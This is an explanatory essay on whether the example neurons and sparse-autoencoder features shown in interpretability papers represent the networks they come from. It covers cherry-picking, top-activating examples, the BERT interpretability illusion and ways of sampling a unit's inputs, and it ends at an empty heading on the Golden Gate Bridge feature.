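# How well the examples shown in neural network interpretability research represent the network

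## What an example in an interpretability paper is taken to show

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind image recognition and chatbots. A network turns its input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers design the learning process without specifying what the network learns, and the result is a very large set of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. Their papers can't describe every component, so they explain a network partly through examples, such as a component that detects curves, another that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, or the steps behind the answer to one prompt. How well these examples represent the rest of the network depends on how the researchers picked them and which conclusion a reader draws.

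### Neurons and features

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and it "fires" when that number is above zero. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation at each token.

Some neurons match a single property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that this seemed rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A neuron in the image network Inception v1 fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

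The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each of many concepts its own direction, with some interference between them, and any one neuron then takes part in many concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy case of a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each of which calls for a different next word. Training favors a neuron that fires for two unrelated contexts, because the average prediction error is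 then ln 2, about 0.69, compared with ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for only one.

For this reason much recent work looks for directions in the space of activations and leaves single neurons aside. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few parts:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations in one layer at one token (512 numbers in the model of Bricken and colleagues), and b is an offset that is the same for every token. Each dᵢ is a direction, a list with the same number of entries as x, scaled to length one. The number fᵢ(x), zero or above, is how much of direction i the token contains, and Σᵢ adds up the contributions of all the directions. Training pushes the sum close to x and penalizes the total size of the fᵢ(x), which leaves nearly all of them at zero for any given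 token. Each direction is a feature, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. The set that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 features for those 512 neurons. Below, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

The word "feature" needs care because in ordinary speech it also means a property of the input. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing to any. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the network does with that concept. SAE training guarantees neither. It yields directions that are good for rebuilding x, and researchers have to find out afterwards whether a particular direction deserves a name.

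Researchers usually begin studying a unit in a neural network by looking at what activates it. They may run a large dataset through the network and collect the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the unit's activation is highest. Or they may use feature visualization, in which an optimization procedure adjusts an image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible.

### A typical figure

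The best-known example of a single feature comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Feature 31,164,353 is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" and is shown with a few snippets of text that mention the bridge. The more strongly the feature activates on a token, the deeper the token's highlight. Papers on image networks use the same format. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) presents each feature with a feature visualization, a row of top-activating images with heatmaps, and a description written by a person.

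In statistics, the population is the whole group one wants to know about, the sample is the part one has examined, and the selection rule is the procedure used to pick the sample. Examples are representative if one can use them to infer a stated property of the population with known error, which depends mostly on the selection rule. Templeton and colleagues describe their snippets as representative examples from the top 20 inputs for each feature, so the population is those 20 inputs. Each feature fires on many more inputs, and the paper links to a larger random sample of those.

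An example unit also comes from a larger population of units, and papers choose from that population in different ways. Templeton and colleagues say they picked the features in one part of their paper for their straightforward interpretations. They wanted only to show that interpretable features exist and did not intend the examples to be representative. The figure in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* instead groups features by how confidently and how accurately people could name them. It shows some from every combination, including features that people named neither confidently nor accurately.

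### Four inferences from one picture

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, list three assumptions that pictures of single units encourage: that the picture represents how the unit behaves, that the unit is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that the unit's behaviour represents the network's. Papers usually don't mention a fourth assumption, that what is true of the network under study is also true of other networks. Any of these four assumptions can be false while the others are true.

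A reader who sees only the inputs that activate a feature most strongly can think its label fits better than it does. The strongest inputs of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all references to the bridge, but the feature also responds more weakly to similar bridges, other tourist attractions and other monuments. Bricken and colleagues measured this pattern for a feature that responds to Arabic script. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic; when it was barely active, 25% were. Of all the tokens it fired on, 81% were Arabic. The label is still a good one, since Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens.

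Feature visualization can also mislead by producing an image unlike those a neuron responds to, a point Leavitt and Morcos take from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. If a neuron responds to images of random static, an optimizer searching for its ideal input may return a plain gray square, because static varies randomly around gray. Actual static doesn't look like that. An image has as many dimensions as it has pixels, and in a space that large, almost all random images lie far from plain gray, at about the same distance.

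A label can also fit every input in the figure while the unit fails to fire on other inputs of the same kind. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) documents eight SAE features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 on an automatic test of fit but whose sensitivity was zero. Sensitivity measures how reliably a feature fires on newly generated texts of the same kind. For three of the eight, the way the generated texts began may explain the result. A label may also name the wrong property. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated parts of the Claude study on the open model Llama 3.1 and found a feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" that fires on the letters "coff", in "coffin" as well as "coffee". When they suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model's continuation mentioned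 a casket.

Even a correct label for a unit does not establish that the unit is what the network uses to handle the thing labeled. The Arabic feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Several more features respond to Arabic and related scripts. The Arabic feature is thus one of a group that together handle Arabic text, which its top inputs could not show. To test whether a unit is responsible for a behavior, researchers have to intervene on the unit and observe the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can influence what the model writes, and that its influence matches the label. It is weaker evidence about ordinary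 use, where the activation never gets near that value.

One well-behaved unit is weak evidence about the rest of the network's units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that about 65% of the features in its 34-million-feature sparse autoencoder did not fire on a sample of ten million tokens. That figure doesn't show how many of the features that did fire are as clear-cut as the paper's Golden Gate Bridge feature.

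Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes networks in terms of samples and populations. A researcher interested in only one model can stop once that model is mapped, but most papers aim at something more general. They need to decide what counts as "the same" component in another model, which could be one with the same function, one in the same place, or one that forms at the same stage of training. Trott followed attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, in four sizes of the Pythia models, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting point. Heads that attend to the immediately preceding token appeared in all of them after about a thousand training steps. In the smallest model, these heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in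 others, so their early formation was consistent across runs but their layer was not. The models in this study are closely related, and Trott points out that even the full set of existing models is not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes.

Evidence is mixed on whether SAE features recur when training is repeated. Bricken and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start and found a counterpart in it for each of their four showcase features (Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as text), with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. But Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur even when researchers retrain only the SAE, on the same data with a new random seed, and that the stable features are the frequent, semantically clear ones. Such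 features also make good figures, so the four showcase features were probably a favourable test.

### "This exists", "this is typical", "this explains most of it"

Authors may use an example to claim that something exists in a network, that it is typical, or that it explains most of what the network does. *Towards Monosemanticity* is unusual in that it makes all three claims about one network and presents the evidence for each separately.

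An existence proof needs only one case, so how that case was selected hardly matters. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked their showcase features, choosing ones that were easy to check by computer, which is fine for this purpose. But an existence proof must examine its case in depth. For each feature, they set out to establish that the context is present when the feature fires, that the feature usually fires when the context is present, that it has a fitting effect on the output, that no single neuron does the same job, and that a second network has a counterpart. Leavitt and Morcos caution that finding one selective neuron is a weak result unless one knows how many would turn up by chance. A search through millions of units could find many that way.

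A claim that an example is typical is a claim about a proportion, so it depends almost entirely on how the examples were selected. Bricken and colleagues first excluded 168 features that never fired and 292 that almost never did, which left 3,636 of the 4,096. One co-author then rated 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which, on inputs from across the whole activation range. The median score was 12 for a feature at a given level of activation and 0 for a neuron, and the team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. Templeton and colleagues, after showcasing selected features, also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features were again more interpretable on average. Even when the median score is high, a sizeable minority of units may be impossible to interpret.

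The same rules apply to counterexamples. Ronge and colleagues state that they lacked the resources to be exhaustive or properly representative. Their coffin case shows that labels can't be taken at face value, and they are right that the existence of some interpretable features does not imply that most features are interpretable. But a single case can't show how often labels are wrong.

Supporting a claim to explain most of what a network does requires measuring the whole. Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared how much this worsened text prediction with how much switching the layer off did. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and a much larger SAE of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. These figures include the contribution of features whether or not anyone can say what they mean,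 so they don't measure human understanding. A stricter test would feed the network activations predicted from the features' written descriptions. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens, and they did not run the test.

None of the three claims implies a stronger one. Most units could be interpretable while the rest account for most of the network's behaviour, or a few atypical units could account for a large part of it.

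### The pull of a vivid picture

The distinctions need spelling out even if the caveats are in the papers. Leavitt and Morcos argue that an evocative graphic gives a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful to what it depicts. People find spaces of thousands of dimensions hard to think about, and a picture of one unit offers something familiar instead. Researchers who inspect pictures by eye can also cherry-pick without meaning to, or see what they expected to see, as in a Rorschach inkblot test.

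Leavitt and Morcos's best evidence comes from a related technique, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Several methods produced nearly the same convincing map after experimenters had scrambled the network's parameters, so the map could hardly have shown what the network had learned. Such maps did not help people predict what a network would do in one study, and helped only a little in another. Leavitt and Morcos have no comparable experiment on what readers conclude from pictures of single units, so that part of their case rests on analogy. The analogy is plausible, since top-activating examples are visually appealing in much the same way.

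Researchers can still use pictures, according to "Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research", which calls intuition an indispensable first step and prefers an intuitive method to an unintuitive one if the two are otherwise equal. It objects to stopping there, and shows how to go further with a series of hypotheses about neurons selective for some property. "Selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to be wrong. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" can be tested, but a success would show only that such neurons exist. A better hypothesis predicts that accuracy will fall when selective neurons are switched off. The best hypothesis also predicts where and by how much. For example, switching off curve-selective neurons should hurt the recognition of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on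 directions spread across many neurons, removing a curve direction of that kind should hurt more than switching off individual neurons.

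## How examples are selected on the way to publication

The few units that a reader sees have passed through several rounds of selection, most of which favor units that are easy to understand. Researchers choose one network and one layer, look at some of its units, describe those they can, and put a few in a figure. Reviewers accept some of the papers, and journalists report on a small number of the results. Researchers can make sensible choices in good faith at every step and still produce a figure that resembles very little of the network.

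### From the network to the page

Researchers first choose a network. They often try out methods on small networks with simple tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, as Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on interpretability. Researchers then choose a layer. *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in Inception v1 that respond to curved lines, gives practical reasons for its choice: artificial curves are simple to generate, and the neurons lie only a couple of layers from the input, so researchers can trace every connection back to the image. These are good reasons to start there, but they also suggest that the neurons will be clearer than those in the rest of the network. In language models, later layers tend to be more polysemantic and harder to explain, according to research that van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026)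 summarize in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

Researchers can't look through millions of features one by one, so they often sort them by some score and read from the top, or search for a concept they already have in mind. If the score is noisy, some features rank near the top by luck. Other features are excluded before anyone looks at them. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples per feature, they lost 51% of their features from Apertus-8B, an open language model. The number of features that fired also depended on the text. Among those they sampled from a smaller model, Pythia-160M, 258 fired at least once on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. Any average over the remaining features therefore describes only those that fire often enough to study.

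A unit then needs a description, and whether it gets one depends partly on the researchers' patience. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that proposed studying image networks neuron by neuron, describes some neurons that confused the team at first. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch of the image and smooth texture on the other. The team eventually concluded that they help find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. With less time, the researchers might have dismissed them as uninterpretable. So this step can also make a network look less orderly than it is, because the units without a description include some that nobody has worked out yet.

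A figure has room for only a handful of the units that have descriptions, and authors have good reason to print the ones readers will recognize without a long caption. The work then goes through peer review and sometimes reaches the press, which doesn't always favor units that are easy to describe. Olah and colleagues mention media articles that took up strong versions of the opposite view, such as the claim that image networks rely mainly on texture. Many of the underlying papers were more careful. Journalists may prefer strong claims to qualified ones, whichever side they support, but the essay's account of the coverage is an impression, without a count of articles.

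### What eight clean units show

Suppose 500 of a network's 10,000 units (5%) are clean, meaning that each responds to one thing a person can name. Researchers want eight clean units for a figure. If they check units in random order, they will need to check about 160 on average (8 ÷ 0.05). If they check 300, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least eight.

A full search of a network's 10,000 units will find eight clean ones to show in a figure whenever at least eight exist, whether the total is ten or half the network. The figure therefore rules out only shares of clean units below 0.08%. It is equally probable if 5% of units are clean or if 50% are, so a reader learns almost nothing from it about which is true.

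If 5% of units are clean and eight are drawn at random, the chance that all eight are clean is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. About two-thirds of such draws would contain no clean units.

| Share of units that are clean | Clean units in the network | Chance that a full search finds eight | Chance that eight random draws are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100% | about 1 in 10 million billion |
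| 5% | 500 | 100% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100% | about 1 in 256 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 100% | about 43% |

All this assumes that researchers can reliably tell which units are clean. Suppose they search 10,000 units, and 1% of the units that aren't clean look clean by accident on the inputs they check. If 500 units are clean, the search also turns up 95 false ones, about one in six of everything it finds. If only ten are clean, it turns up about 100 false ones, roughly nine in ten of everything it finds. A wide search for something rare therefore needs a second test on fresh inputs, even if the researchers claim only that such units exist.

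### Karpathy's 5%

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015), an early and widely read blog post, describes several interpretable cells and estimates how common such cells are. The recurrent networks in the post read text one character at a time and keep a running memory of what they have read. Each number in that memory is a cell. One cell was active inside web addresses, and another was active inside the double square brackets of Wikipedia's markup. Andrej Karpathy introduced his four examples as ones he "found and thought were interesting or interpretable (many also aren't)". He estimated that about 5% of cells behaved in interesting and interpretable ways, and added that a large portion did nothing he could interpret.

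One of the networks in the post had three layers of 512 cells, so 5% would be about 77 cells, enough for a great many figures. Karpathy does not explain how he arrived at the number, how many cells he looked at or what he counted as interpretable, so it is best taken as one experienced person's estimate. Even so, it gives readers a rough idea of how common interpretable cells are, which they could not get from more pictures.

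The research paper that followed a few weeks later leaves out the estimate. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) present "several examples" of interpretable cells from their best networks, trained on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code. They claim that such cells exist, which to their knowledge no one had shown on real data, and the examples support this claim well. One cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although the training procedure could not directly pick up dependencies longer than 100. But a reader of the paper alone can't tell whether such cells make up 5% of the network or most of it.

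The same paper also has results that don't depend on which cells the authors chose to show. They compared the network's predictions over a whole test set with those of a simpler model that sees only the previous 20 characters. In the Linux code, the network was much better than the simpler model at predicting a closing brace when the opening brace was more than 20 characters back. This is evidence that the network as a whole uses distant text, regardless of how its individual cells behave.

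### The charge of cherry-picking

Räuker and colleagues write that "cherry-picking is harmful and pervasive" in interpretability research. They argue that because networks are hard to interpret, many papers showcase individual, highly successful applications of a method, often in toy models. They accept that such cases are useful as illustrations but object to judging a method by them.

Selective examples lead people to overestimate a method. The survey cites a dozen works in which some technique performed well on only a fraction of examples. Selection also affects which methods the field develops, a slower but probably more serious harm. For example, a method that looks for each concept in a combination of neurons is more general than one that looks for it in a single neuron. If papers show only concepts that have their own neuron, the two methods look equally good, and the field has little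 reason to prefer the one that could handle harder cases.

Räuker and colleagues propose that researchers also try to explain neurons and tasks they did not choose for convenience. These could be drawn at random or adversarially, by searching for cases where the method is likely to fail. If the method works only in limited cases, the paper should say so. A random draw gives an idea of the method's average performance. An adversarial draw can expose a weakness that a small random sample would miss, but it can't show how common that weakness is.

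Frivolous neurons complicate this proposal. The same survey uses this term for neurons that engineers can remove with little or no effect on the output. A random sample will include some of them, and a method may fail to explain them because they do nothing worth explaining. Researchers who follow the proposal would therefore need to report how much their sampled units matter to the network as well as how many they could explain.

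### What researchers have counted

The charge is plausible, but it is based on impressions. Räuker and colleagues read widely, so their judgment deserves weight, but they do not tally how the papers they surveyed chose their examples. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a more recent review, warns of "cherry-picked" achievements, but it cites earlier critics and adds no count of its own. In an appendix, van der Ben and colleagues give a narrative review of how researchers evaluate SAEs. They cover how the choice of inputs affects the description of a feature, but do not tally how papers pick the features they display.

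*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) codes how well ten papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. This small audit shows that it would be feasible to code and count how papers select their examples, using a larger, random sample.

The nearest thing to a count is an older and broader review. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining AI models, all from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three supported its method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing, though this share fell over the period. Most of the methods explain single predictions rather than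 units. The review also recorded only what kind of evidence each paper gave, not how the examples were chosen, so a paper with only anecdotes may have picked them fairly.

Few papers ask outside people whether an explanation makes sense, though estimates vary widely. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in one in five of the papers they reviewed. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share at 0.7% of all papers on explainable AI. That is probably too low, because it comes from a keyword search that would miss user studies described only in the body of a paper. It also covers a much wider literature, including papers that propose no method.

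The best evidence on peer review comes from other fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology between ordinary papers and Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the result. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of the 71 Registered Reports. If the two groups tested equally plausible ideas and selective publication explained all of this large gap, a positive result would have been about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. Both assumptions are doubtful, because researchers may use Registered Reports for riskier ideas and can also turn a negative result into a positive one by changing the analysis.

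In a field closer to interpretability, McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of the kind that describe fluid flow. Of these, 76 (93%) reported that machine learning beat standard numerical methods. Machine learning might really be better, so this share alone would not prove bias, but 60 of the 76 articles made an unfair comparison. Some, for example, ran the standard method at a higher accuracy than the new one, which slowed the standard method down. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, which did better than machine learning in seven. They concentrated on highly cited articles about simpler problems, so their result doesn't show how often this happens across the field.

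How far this carries over to interpretability is uncertain, but the incentives are similar. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) describes gatekeeping against negative results across machine learning, with few outlets for them apart from "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a workshop at the NeurIPS conference. Interpretability may be worse off in one respect. A skeptic can re-measure the running time of a solver for fluid equations, but a team that spends months on a layer and can't make sense of it has no comparable number to publish and may not write a paper at all.

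Some negative results do get published. Van der Ben and colleagues cite two papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue, in which SAEs did not consistently outperform simpler methods on practical tasks. SAEs were already popular by then, which made evidence against them newsworthy. A failed attempt to interpret an ordinary group of neurons would be harder to publish.

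### The case for looking where things are clear

Researchers who defend selected examples argue that a young science has to find phenomena before it can count them. *Zoom In* makes this argument most fully. Olah and colleagues were writing partly for skeptics who suspected that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistakes. They could pick the clearest case because they only needed to show that such neurons exist. *Curve Detectors* has the same modest aim. It concedes that not every neuron is meaningful and tries to persuade skeptics that at least curve detectors exist.

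*Zoom In* offers seven arguments that these neurons detect curves:

- Images optimized to activate them contain curves.
- The photographs that activate them most strongly contain curves at the expected angle.
- They respond to artificial curves and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When the researchers rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle took over.
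- The connections leading into the neurons amount to a readable procedure for finding curves.
- Later neurons use them to build circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
- When the researchers set the connections by hand according to that procedure, the result behaved much like the original.

The later tests address the worry about selection. If someone picks a neuron because its top photographs show curves, those photographs might show curves by luck. Luck would be unlikely to make the neuron also respond to artificial curves that nobody had used to pick it, or to make its connections look like a procedure for finding curves. After such tests, the fact that researchers went looking for this neuron does little to weaken the claim about it. Räuker and colleagues would probably agree, since they hold that interpretability methods generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test.

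The disagreement is over how far the examples generalize. Olah and colleagues warn that their essay may give "an overly rosy picture", and then discuss a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. They call their evidence that the same features form in different networks anecdotal. But they also write that, after thousands of hours studying neurons, they believe the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable. This is a claim about a proportion, and the essay supports it with experience and a few illustrative cases. Thousands of hours of study are better evidence than eight pictures, but readers can't tell which neurons the team studied in that time or how many it gave up on.

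The essay's last argument is that Robert Hooke's drawings of what he saw through a microscope, including the first picture of a cell, were qualitative and still changed biology. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only measurements count as science. As a forecast for interpretability, the comparison has its own selection problem, because people remember the drawings that led somewhere. *Zoom In* itself gives a reason for caution. Theodor Schwann, one of the founders of cell theory, made three general claims about cells in 1839, and the third, that they form the way crystals do, was badly wrong.

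Six years after *Zoom In*, *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that most work on the mechanisms inside networks is still "fundamentally descriptive". It recalls that researchers were misled early on by neurons that respond to a single class of output. These neurons seemed a promising way to understand a network, until Leavitt and Morcos found in later experiments that such selectivity could harm performance. The neurons were real and the hypothesis was reasonable, but the neurons' clear responses didn't show that the network depended on them.

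## Checking whether the inputs shown represent the unit

Even a unit chosen fairly can mislead readers if the inputs shown for it are unusual. Papers usually show the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which are a tiny, extreme fraction of all the inputs that activate it. A different dataset would often give different top inputs.

### What the strongest inputs leave out

Ronge and colleagues found a feature in the open model Llama 3.1 that is labeled as being about climate change but fires on nearly 97% of all tokens. In ten million tokens it would fire about 9.7 million times, so a figure with its top 20 inputs would show about one in every 480,000 firings. Even if all 20 were about climate change, a reader would learn nothing about the other firings.

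Other features in the same model activate most strongly on a marker that opens every text. One of them, supposedly a detector of the word "this", reaches an activation of 245 on that marker, where values can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary text. Unless researchers leave the marker out, the top-activating examples for such a feature will all be the beginnings of texts.

Most units are less peculiar, but their strongest inputs can still show only one of the things they respond to. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing when researchers look only at the top examples, but to several when they also look at examples with weaker activations. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to Korean text and half as strongly to academic citations. If the dataset has at least 20 Korean passages that activate the neuron strongly, its top 20 inputs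 will all be Korean. If the dataset has no Korean, the same neuron will seem to detect citations.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this happens often in a real network. BERT is a language model from 2018 that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the team treated each number in the final layer's list as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model:

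- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia
- 203,736 sentences from a random part of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

The paper's main example is neuron 221. The Quora questions that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, its strongest inputs were sentences that began with a date, such as one about a Royal Air Force pilot who rammed a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, its strongest inputs described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who searched only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear and confident label, but a different one for each dataset.

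To find out how common this was, the team picked neurons at random and collected the ten sentences from a dataset that most strongly activated each one. They did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked at each set and noted any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the set was random.

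| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Within a single dataset, most neurons seemed to have a meaning. Across the four datasets, however, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron after merging equivalent ones, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one. The sample was small. The neuron counts for the four datasets add up to 25, so the annotators probably followed well under 25 different neurons from one dataset to another.

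Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a larger test, without annotators, for meanings that do carry over between datasets. They sorted the sentences in each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily rarer from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in any single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still about four times the 0.5% expected if the trends in different datasets were unrelated (0.27 × 0.23 × 0.30 × 0.28). So some neurons do track something that holds across datasets, though the words involved were mostly very common ones such as "can", "is" and "that".

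### Why the patterns changed

The paper offers three explanations for the illusion, and they can all be true together.

One explanation is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually tell which dataset a sentence came from using the 768 numbers that represent it. When the team compared a neuron's top ten sentences in two datasets, the ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every sentence in one list activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence in the other. Merging the two datasets would not have revealed both patterns then, because the top ten would all have come from one of them.

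This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If one sentence lies far out in a direction, its near neighbors probably do too, and they will resemble it. Annotators then see what the cluster has in common, which may have little to do with the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing the top sentences' similarity to each other with their similarity to their nearest neighbors in the whole dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. Such a difference would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are low, and the evidence was weaker in two of the four datasets taken alone.

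A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. A Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the team removed these outliers.

The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. Six annotators shared the work, and they averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set, so some of the patterns reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

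How far this applies to today's features is uncertain. The full analysis covers only BERT's final layer, with an informal look at two earlier ones, and every BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence. An SAE feature is at zero on most text, so changing the dataset is less likely to produce an unrelated set of top inputs. The choice of dataset can still hide part of what a feature does. Templeton and colleagues took their text examples for Claude 3 Sonnet from the Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections that contain none of the formatted conversations used to train Claude as an assistant. They caution that the examples may therefore fail to show features that are mainly about such conversations. The advice in the BERT paper, to check every interpretation on several datasets, is easy to follow and applies to any kind of unit.

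### Ways to sample a unit's inputs

A second dataset does not help if researchers again look only at the inputs that activate the unit most. They can choose inputs in several other ways, each suited to a different question.

| Inputs shown | What they estimate | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The top 20 | What drives the unit to its maximum in this dataset | Nearly all firings |
| Random firings | How often the label fits when the unit fires | Rare, strong firings |
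| Equal numbers from each tenth of the firings, ranked by activation (deciles) | The same share, with every tenth covered | Differences within the top tenth |
| Equal numbers from evenly spaced activation intervals | How well the label fits at each level of activation | How common each level is |
| Inputs on which the unit does not fire | How often the unit misses what its label covers | What else makes the unit fire |

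Deciles, which each contain the same number of firings, are easy to confuse with activation intervals, which each cover an equal share of the activation range regardless of how many firings fall within it. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on the top examples. Templeton and colleagues also drew random examples from evenly spaced intervals.

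The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a unit fires 10,000 times, 9,000 of them in the lowest of 11 intervals, and the label fits 20% of these weak firings and 95% of the other 1,000.

- **Top examples only:** the label fits about 95% of them.
- **Average over intervals:** one interval scores 20% and ten score 95%, so the average is (20 + 10 × 95) ÷ 11, or 88%.
- **Count of firings:** the label fits 1,800 weak firings and 950 stronger ones, which is 2,750 out of 10,000, or 27.5%. Deciles give the same figure, because nine of the ten tenths consist of weak firings.

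Both 88% and 27.5% are correct, but the first describes a typical level of activation and the second a typical firing. A paper that reports only the average over intervals will mislead many readers about how the unit usually behaves. Stating the share of firings in each interval prevents this, because it lets readers calculate the 27.5% as a weighted average (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95%).

A random sample of firings can miss the strongest ones. If the 1,000 stronger firings are spread evenly over the ten upper intervals, the highest interval contains 100, or 1% of all firings. A random sample of 20 firings has an 82% chance of including none of them. Since the strongest firings may matter most to the network's output, researchers have good reason to sample them deliberately, as long as they don't present the result as typical.

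A sample of the inputs a unit fires on cannot show which inputs fit the label but fail to make it fire. If the dataset in this example held 5,500 passages that fit the label, the unit would have fired on only half of them. To find the other half, researchers have to collect inputs that fit the label and check whether the unit fires on them. Inputs drawn at random from the whole dataset are little use, because hardly any will relate to the label.

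All these percentages also depend on how researchers decide that a label fits, and a poor fit at weak activations is sometimes a fault in the measurement. Bricken and colleagues checked a feature for DNA sequences with a computer test that recognized only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The feature and the test often disagreed at weak activations. When the team looked at a grid of random examples, the feature was right in all but two of the disagreements. For example, the test had rejected a sequence with a space in it.

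### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

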